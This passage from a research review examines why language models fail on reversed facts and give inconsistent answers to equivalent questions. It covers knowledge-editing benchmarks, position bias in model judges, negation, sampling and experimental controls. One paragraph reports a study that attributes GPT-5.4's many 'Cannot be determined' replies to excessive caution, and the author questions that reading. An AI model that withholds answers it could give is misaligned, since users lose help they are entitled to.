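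In the simplest test, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained small models from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, holding back the reverse of 200 facts. Of the other two tests in the table, one used Lampinen and colleagues' comparisons between nonsense words, and the other used Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. The figures are the percentage of held-back reverse questions answered correctly.

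| Test | Masked language modelling | Masking for decoder-only models | Either remedy, if the source is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Ordinary next-token training stayed near 0% on all of these tests. The table doesn't show that masked language modelling is the better remedy, because the models differ as well as the training methods. For the nonsense words and the celebrities, the masked language modelling results come from BERT-Large (340 million weights), while the decoder-only results come from Gemma-3 4B (about 4 billion).

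The right-hand column shows results when the training program could hide the relation or the target but never the source, A. The models still read A and B together in every text, and the BERT-type models could still look at the words on both sides, yet reverse accuracy fell to 0%. A model must therefore be trained to predict A before it can recall A from B, and the remedies depend on that training.

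On the invented entities, the researchers also tried hiding different parts of the facts. The decoder-only model had some success whenever they sometimes hid the source. Masked language modelling succeeded reliably only when they hid both the source and the target. In another variant, they hid the source and the relation but never the target, and then asked for the target in the original order. The model scored 0%, even though it had seen the target in every training example and used it as a clue thousands of times.

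We would expect these results if a model stores each direction of a fact separately and learns each one only from training in that direction. They don't prove this, because the model could instead store the fact once and still need training to recall it in each direction.

The models learned something about the relation between A and B as well as the pairing. If they had learned only that A and B belong together, they should say "A" whenever they see B. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this by giving them B with the wrong relation. For example, after learning that femp are more dangerous than glon, a model had to complete "glon are more dangerous than …", and it never answered "femp".

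The researchers next recorded the activity of the models' MLP layers at the point where the model has to supply the missing name, once for "A > …" and once for "B < …". They then measured the cosine distance between the two sets of activity, which is 0 when both point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Averaged over 20 facts, the distance between a fact and its reverse remained large under both remedies. For masked language modelling, it was much larger than the distance between two readings of the same fact, one with the blank and one without.

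The distance is weaker evidence of separate records than it may seem. At the point of measurement, one state has to lead to the answer B and the other to the answer A, so the two should differ even if both come from a single record. A shared record might also be active elsewhere, such as at the position of the name in the question. The paper is also inconsistent about the details. According to its results section, facts with the same source are closer together in the decoder-only model, but according to its conclusion, they cluster more strongly under masked language modelling.

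Even if the two states are far apart, the model might get from one to the other by the same step every time. In word vectors, for example, the step from "man" to "woman" is similar to the step from "king" to "queen". To look for such a step, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the state for each reverse fact from the state for its forward fact. For comparison, they also subtracted from the forward state the states of other facts, which had the same source, the same relation or nothing in common with the forward fact. They then used a linear probe to identify which differences came from true reversals, where guessing would be right half the time.

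In the decoder-only model, the probe did no better than guessing when the other fact was unrelated or had only the same relation. It detected no difference between going from a fact to its reverse and going to any other fact. Under masked language modelling, the probe failed mainly when the other fact had the same source, which suggests that these models organize facts partly by the people or things they concern. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both remedies probably store the two directions as separate entries, but add that a linear probe can't rule out a more complicated rule for getting from one to the other.

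A failed probe is also weak evidence, because a better classifier or more examples might find what it missed. The models were small by current standards, and the distances were calculated from only 20 facts. The fall to 0% is the strongest result because it doesn't depend on interpreting the network's activity.

These models' behaviour also shows some sharing, which the phrase "two records" can hide. For the held-back facts, the training texts contained "… > B" but never "B < …", and the models could still answer the second form. What they learned from one wording was available in the other, as in Jeon and colleagues' one-layer model. Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that one could call this generalization, and that whether it uses separate memories is "an implementation debate". Their study didn't change one direction and test the other, which would help to settle that debate.

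### Changing a fact in one direction

Researchers have run such transfer tests on editing methods, which change one fact in a finished model without retraining it, for instance because the fact is out of date. They run these tests because the model will contradict itself if an edit changes only one form of the fact.

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called BAKE to measure this. In one example, they edit a model to state that Paris is the capital of England, then ask it for the capital of England. The model should answer "Paris" if it applies the edit in both directions, and will still answer "London" if it doesn't. The researchers kept only edits for which the unedited model gave the original answer to the reverse question, so any success must come from the edit. They have since extended the study to newer models. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, in per cent.

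| Editing method | Question in the edited direction | Reverse question | Reverse question answered yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4 | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| WISE | 98.6 | 4.1 | 41.2 |
| IKE | 98.0 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

ROME and AlphaEdit change weights in the layers where the model seems to look up facts, and WISE stores its edits in an added memory. All three fail almost completely on the open reverse question. After ROME made Geoffrey Chaucer the author of a Sherlock Holmes story, the model named the story when asked about Chaucer, but named Conan Doyle when asked about the story. The results are almost the same for Qwen-3 8B, a 2025 model. With ROME, it answered 98.1% of the questions in the edited direction and 0.3% of the reverse ones.

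IKE does much better because it leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact, with some solved examples, in the prompt. Its success is therefore another case of a model reversing a fact given in its context. Even so, it got only about half of the open reverse questions right, and when it failed, the model mostly gave the original answer.

An edit could make "Paris" somewhat more likely as the capital of England and still leave "London" as the model's top answer. To check for such partial success, Xu and colleagues compared the probabilities of both answers before and after editing. For most methods, the probability of the new answer stayed the same or fell, and the probability of the original answer hardly changed.

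An edit with ROME raised the share of "yes" answers to yes-or-no questions from zero to 35%, but the model can answer these questions without having learned the reverse. "Is the capital of England Paris?" mentions Paris, so the model can check the answer using what the edit stored about Paris. Similarly, in multiple-choice questions about invented people, models could pick a name from a list even when they couldn't produce it unaided. Some of the "yes" answers may also come from a general increase in the tendency to agree, which the benchmark doesn't measure separately.

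As with sums, a lack of transfer doesn't prove that the models had two records before the edit. It is weakest as evidence for ROME, which is designed to change what the model retrieves when given one particular name. Fine-tuning isn't designed to do this, so its failure to transfer is more informative.

Diffusion models answer reverse questions better than left-to-right models do, so they provide a further test. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) report in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* that editing methods borrowed from left-to-right models still leave the reverse answer unchanged in diffusion models. They traced where LLaDA looks up a fact by hiding a name and then restoring the network's activity step by step. Restoring the first nine layers at the name's position brought back 94% of the lost probability. In these layers, the network first mixes the wording of the relation into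 the position of whichever name is visible, then uses the result to find the other name. The same layers therefore look up the fact in both directions, but each lookup starts from a different name and requires a different entry.

Guo and colleagues' own editing method writes two entries into those layers, one for each direction. This raised the share of correct reverse answers on BAKE from 22.4% to 63.2% for LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% for Dream-7B, another diffusion model. The result fits the account that masked training fills two parts of the grid separately. If a single record served both directions, one entry should have been enough, unless the method for writing it missed the shared part.

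### Small models in which the change carries over

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, found models that do pass the transfer test. They trained left-to-right models with 206 million weights from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families of ten people each. For half of the families, the texts included all 36 facts about husbands, wives, parents, children and siblings. For the other half, the texts left out who was whose father or mother, and the models had to infer this from facts such as who was whose son.

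All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but only some could name the missing parents. Every model with a weight decay below 1.0 failed. At higher values, some became almost perfect and others still failed, depending on the random starting point. All the models used the same architecture and texts, and some succeeded, so left-to-right training doesn't make the reversal curse inevitable. However, the texts contained thousands of examples of how the relations fit together, far more than Berglund and colleagues' training set did.

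Kim and colleagues then made 50 edits to each of two representative models, one that had failed the reversal test and one that had passed it. Each edit gave a woman a new husband by fine-tuning only the output part of one MLP layer. All the edited families came from the half with complete facts, so the models had been trained on the original marriage stated in both directions. After the edit, they asked the model for the new husband's wife, the children's father and the new husband's children, none of which was part of the edit.

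Both models almost always gave the new husband when the question was about the woman. On the reverse question, the model that had failed the reversal test changed almost none of its answers, while the model that had passed changed many of them correctly. The change also did less damage to unrelated facts in the model that had passed. In that model, a change in one direction carried over to the other, even though the model could have learned each direction from separate training texts. This is the best evidence in these studies that a language model can store a relation in a form that both directions share.

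To find out what that form might be, the researchers represented each person by a vector s or o taken from the network, and each relation by a matrix M. They then looked for a matrix that gives

sᵀ M o ≈ 1 if o is the husband of s, and ≈ 0 otherwise.

In such a bilinear structure, one matrix represents a relation in both directions. Since sᵀ M o equals oᵀ Mᵀ s, swapping the matrix's rows and columns turns the relation "husband" into "wife". In the middle layers of the successful model, the fitted matrices identified the right person more than 95% of the time. In the failed model, they were right little more often than the one time in three expected from knowing only the family and the relation. Across the models, the accuracy of these matrices correlated strongly with how well an edit spread to related facts (R² = 0.939).

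Kim and colleagues also checked that the swapped "husband" matrix finds wives. This adds less than it seems to, because their fitting method uses the same vectors for both partners and the list of wives is just the list of husbands read the other way. The matrix fitted to "wife" therefore has to be the swapped "husband" matrix. The correlation is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the bilinear structure causes edits to spread, since strong weight decay may favour models in which the structure is present and edits spread. Intervening on the structure would be a more direct test, which Kim and colleagues leave for later work.

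The score for related facts also combines several kinds of question, so it doesn't isolate how often the wife's name changed. Each new husband had the same family name as the old one, which narrows the possible answers to the members of one family. The models were trained only on neat, complete statements about families. Kim and colleagues haven't checked whether large pretrained models contain this structure, and they doubt that such models store all their knowledge in one form. BAKE's results suggest that Llama 3 8B doesn't store most of the tested facts in this structure, or that current editing methods don't use it.

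## Other sources of disagreement between equivalent questions

A model can store a fact once, or calculate with a single procedure, and still answer two equivalent questions differently, because it also has to interpret each question and, if the question lists options, match its answer to a letter. Mistakes in these steps can look like evidence of separate stored patterns.

### Negation and wording

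Anyone who knows that cats are mammals can answer "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" if they keep track of the negations. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) put this question and 1,749 others to several commercial models. The questions form 350 families, each with a base question and four reformulations. Some reformulations add a double negation. Others replace a rule with its contrapositive, which turns "if it rains, the street gets wet" into "if the street isn't wet, it isn't raining". A passive-voice rewording serves as a control because it doesn't change the logical structure.

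With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the base questions right, but only 60.3% of the families counted as consistent. This measure is much stricter than an agreement rate, because a family counts only if all five answers are right. Five wrong answers that were compatible with each other would still fail. The detailed results imply that the model got about 91% of all the questions right. At that accuracy, if errors were independent, the model would get all five answers right in 0.91⁵, or 62%, of the families. The drop from 98.9% to 60.3% therefore mostly reflects harder wordings and the need for five right answers instead of one.

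The table shows how often the model got both the base question and a given reformulation right, in per cent.

| Reformulation | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | GPT-5.4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrapositive | 72.4 | 94.5 | 93.8 | 98.6 |
| Double negation | 84.6 | 92.3 | 93.1 | 98.0 |
| Single negation, which reverses the answer | 94.6 | 94.0 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| Passive voice | 98.7 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 99.7 |

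GPT-5.4-mini's failures on double negation are probably misreadings, since it answered the base questions correctly and handled the passive voice well. The contrapositive is a less clear case because it can require an extra inference. If it is raining, the rule "if it rains, the street is wet" directly implies that the street is wet. With the contrapositive, "if the street is not wet, it is not raining", the model has to infer that the street is wet because a dry street would contradict the fact that it is raining.

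A larger benchmark, *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, tested 18 models on 493 sets of related questions, including contrapositives and transitive chains (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C). The most consistent model, GPT-4.1, passed 46.7% of the sets and answered 83.0% of the individual questions correctly. The sets average 3.9 questions. If passing a set requires getting every answer right, independent errors at that accuracy would give a pass rate of about 49%, so this result too is close to what we would expect from the error rate alone.

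Asking for the wrong answers instead of the right ones also causes contradictions. In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) asked GPT-4 for the largest whole number n for which 101 × n² is at most 10,000, with the options 7 to 11. Asked for the correct options, it chose 9, which is right. Asked for the incorrect ones, it listed 9, 10 and 11. To score such cases, Ahn and Yin compare the set C of options that the model calls correct with the set R of options that it does not call incorrect:

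inconsistency = 1 − 2·|C ∩ R| / (|C| + |R|).

Here C is {9} and R is {7, 8}, so the inconsistency is 100%. GPT-4 averaged 40% over three sets of questions, and Llama-3-8B averaged 80%. The score penalizes incomplete lists. If GPT-4 had named only 10 and 11 as incorrect, R would have been {7, 8, 9} and the inconsistency 50%, even though the model would not have listed the right answer as incorrect.

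Two results suggest that negation contributes to the disagreement. GPT-4 was less inconsistent when the prompt explained that the incorrect options are all those that aren't correct. More inconsistent models also tended to make more mistakes on a separate test of negation, though this correlation (0.67) is based on only six models.

A question's wording can mislead a model even without negation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes equivalent maths comparisons worded with "more", "less" or "equal". The models' answers were biased towards whichever of these words the question contained.

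### The position of an option

Developers often use a language model as a judge that picks the better of two texts. The two texts can come in either order, and the verdict should be the same. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, measure this with an order-swap score. For n texts, it is

s = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} 1[F(x_i, x_j) = F(x_j, x_i)],

where F(x_i, x_j) is the text that the model prefers when x_i comes first. The bracket counts 1 if the model prefers the same text in both orders and 0 if it doesn't. A judge that always picks the first text scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 50% on average. On the coherence of summaries, ten models scored between 53% and 78% when they answered directly.

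A low score doesn't mean that the model has no stable view of the texts. Suppose it gives each text a quality θ and adds a bonus b to whichever comes first. It then prefers x_i in first place if

θ_i − θ_j + b > 0.

Suppose a model compares two texts by rating each one and adding a fixed bonus, b, to the text in one of the two positions. Swapping the texts changes the verdict whenever their ratings differ by less than b, even though the ratings stay the same. If b is 1, the verdict changes for texts rated 2.0 and 1.5, but not for texts rated 3.0 and 1.5.

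Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had models compare 200 school texts for ease of understanding, presenting each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text both times for 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. Google's small Gemma-3-4B chose the same text in only 22% of all pairs, and otherwise picked whichever came first. Yet a ranking that combined Gemma's answers from both orders had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, close to the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which chose the same text in 78% of pairs. Gemma's contradictory answers evidently still contained usable information about which texts were easier to understand.

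The preferred position can change with the task. When GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on the school texts but only 3% of the time on student essays. A researcher therefore can't measure the preference on one task and subtract it from the results on another.

An option's position can also outweigh a model's factual knowledge. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example in which Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. It chose option A in all four orders of the options, so it was right only when A was "heat". In the other three orders, "heat" still received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability and option A received nearly all the rest, so the model had some knowledge of the answer but a stronger preference for A.

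A fixed bonus for each position doesn't fully explain why reordering options changes answers. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) gave models questions with 20 options and rearranged only the ones the model had practically ruled out, leaving the serious candidates in place. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, compared with 17.8% when all the options moved. A test can therefore have an order effect even if it keeps the right answer under the same letter.

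### Random sampling

A model that picks its tokens at random can give different answers to the same question. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the answer options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 150 questions right only in the original order and 158 only in the shuffled order, together 30% of the questions.

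Ku attributes these changes to chance because the two counts are nearly equal. That argument is weak because shuffling moves the right answer towards a preferred letter about as often as away from it, so a position preference would also give nearly equal counts. Better evidence for chance is that the model showed no significant preference for any letter. Its answers also varied a great deal when the questions were unchanged. In five runs on each question, it gave the same answer every time on only 35.3% of questions. Even if four of the five answers matched on all the others, two runs would differ on 26% of the test. Some of these differences would be between two wrong answers, so the 26% isn't directly comparable with the 30%, but random sampling could plausibly account for most of the changes.

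When Ahn and Yin repeated their test five times, GPT-4's inconsistency on one set of problems stayed at 38.7%, give or take 0.3 points. This stable average doesn't rule out chance, because individual answers could still vary randomly from run to run. To rule out random sampling as the cause, researchers have to compare repeated answers to each question. Ahn and Yin did this separately and found that Llama-3 and Falcon were comparatively stable from run to run but still contradicted themselves when the prompt was reversed.

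The answers to the swapped sums varied even at temperature zero. Ahn and Yin cite another study in which accuracy differed by up to 10% between identical runs under settings meant to be deterministic.

### Changed instructions

Chat systems usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's question. Subramaniam, in *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, asked four models 120 pairs of logically related questions under six configurations, which varied the system prompt and the request for written reasoning. The models contradicted themselves about twice as often when the two questions in a pair were asked under different configurations as when both were asked under the same one.

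The weights were the same under every configuration, so the extra contradictions came from how the instructions led the model to use what it had stored, not from a difference in what was stored. Identifying these extra contradictions requires a comparison with a constant configuration, since the models also contradicted themselves when only the question changed.

The effect was largest for abductive questions, where the answer is the most likely explanation of something. Prompting for written reasoning reduced contradictions on deductive questions, where the answer follows necessarily from the premises, but increased them on abductive ones, probably because several explanations are often defensible and the model's reasoning may support a different one each time.

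### Questions with more than one reasonable reading

Sometimes the two questions aren't equivalent to a careful reader. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) altered school maths problems to test whether language models reason or match patterns. One version added a clause containing a number that was supposed to make no difference to the answer, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

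A forum post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, describes a March 2026 version of this test. The original altered problems were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. On those 117 problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, none statistically distinguishable from zero.

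In one of the rejected clauses, a basketball player's three-pointers were later reclassified as two-pointers, which plausibly changes the total. A model that recalculates has understood the problem. Other rejections are more debatable. In one, some items had been on sale "last month" for €12 each, and most people would probably ignore an old price.

The new test is weakened by its use of a language model as the auditor, which may reject exactly those clauses that other language models find hard to ignore. The losses would then disappear even if the clauses were clear to people. GPT-5.5, the first auditor, kept 12% of the clauses. A second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36%, and the two agreed only modestly. The losses were indistinguishable from zero with either selection, which makes the result more credible. Human readers who hadn't seen the models' answers would be a better check.

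Ambiguity may also explain an odd result in Gu and Chen's test. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some", and all 119 replies were wrong according to the answer key. Gu and Chen attribute them to excessive caution. But in ordinary speech, "all the guests left" implies that there were guests. In modern logic, the sentence is also true if there were no guests, so it doesn't imply that any guest left. If some of the test questions depend on this difference, "Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer to them.

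### What written reasoning and calculators change

A model that reasons in writing can reduce both questions to the same one before answering, so agreement between its final answers is little evidence about a single pass through the network. For example, given the double negation about cats, it can write that the two negations cancel and then answer "Are cats mammals?"

On Gu and Chen's families with nested negations, GPT-5.4 got all five versions right 50% of the time without reasoning and 94% of the time with high reasoning effort. Its score on the whole benchmark stayed at 86.6% because the "Cannot be determined" answers cancelled the gain. Telling a model to think step by step helped much less than high reasoning effort. For GPT-5.4-mini, the instruction raised the share of consistent families from 60.3% to 61.7%, whereas high reasoning effort raised it to 85.4%.

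Written reasoning can also create disagreement. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to reason before it put pairs of events in order, its score for giving the same answer after the two events were swapped fell from 79.9% to 46.1%. But with reasoning, Phi-3-medium's score on ranking documents rose from 76.3% to 87.3%. They suggest that a model may write down a different standard for each comparison. If so, the contradictions come from the written text, and the model might have avoided them by answering directly.

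External programs can make answers agree too. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, translated a model's answers into logical formulas and had a solver check whether they could all be true at once. When the solver found a conflict, the model had to revise an answer. The share of question sets without a contradiction rose from 56% to 94%, while accuracy on single questions hardly changed. The model and solver produced this improvement together, since the solver found the conflicts.

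Under this way of counting, a model can avoid contradicting itself by committing to neither a statement nor its negation, as Mohammad and Hasan (2026) point out. Salla and colleagues checked for this and found that the share of "unknown" answers stayed between 17% and 19%.

Having a computer do the arithmetic can help locate the source of a model's errors, because it removes calculation mistakes and leaves the others. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reexamined another result from Mirzadeh and colleagues, that accuracy falls when only the names and numbers in a problem change. Only eight of 20 open models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, and the new problems contained larger numbers on average. Długosz and colleagues then had these eight models write a short Python program for each problem, which a computer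 ran. For two small models, phi-2 and gemma-2b, the change in accuracy was significant with at least one prompt in ordinary language but with neither of the Python prompts. This suggests that they set up the new problems about as well as the old ones but made more calculation mistakes. For five others, rewording the worked examples in the prompt was enough to make the change no longer significant. With only 100 original problems, though, the tests could have missed a real difference.

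### Controls

Repeated sampling separates chance from the effect of the form. Suppose a model has a probability p of answering the first form correctly and r of answering the second. Two independent runs, one on each form, give one right and one wrong answer with probability p(1 − r) + r(1 − p). Two runs on the same form do so with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2r(1 − r), depending on the form. Subtracting the average of these two from the first gives

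p(1 − r) + r(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + r(1 − r)] = (p − r)².

The excess is zero if the form makes no difference to the model's chance of success, however often its answers vary.

| Chance of success on 27 + 45 | Chance of success on 45 + 27 | Disagreement between runs of the same form | Disagreement between the two forms | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 95% | 85% | 17.5% | 18.5% | 0.01 |
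| 90% | 10% | 18% | 82% | 0.64 |

In the first case, the answers to the two forms differ half the time, but so do the answers from two runs of the same form. How much more often answers differ between forms than between runs of the same form, averaged over many pairs, measures how strongly the form matters.

The excess can replace Yule's Q in the earlier comparison between rewording a sum and swapping its numbers. If rewording produces as large an excess as swapping, there is no reason to suspect separate heuristics for each order. The system prompt has to stay the same throughout. Each form of a multiple-choice question should be asked with the options in several orders or, better, without the options. People should also check the paraphrases, because a rewording with a second meaning would make the baseline too high.

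To study a single pass, researchers also have to keep the model from writing out steps, and an instruction in the prompt may not be enough. When Ku told GPT-5 to reply with only a letter, its accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 98.8% without the instruction, because it could still reason before replying. Switching off that reasoning, which only two of the eight tested models allowed, lowered its accuracy to 95.5%. Even with reasoning off, a model can write out steps in its visible reply, so researchers also have to limit the reply to the answer and disable any calculator. If swapping the numbers still matters more than rewording the question under these conditions, the cause lies in how the network reads or processes the two orders, and separate heuristics become a serious explanation.
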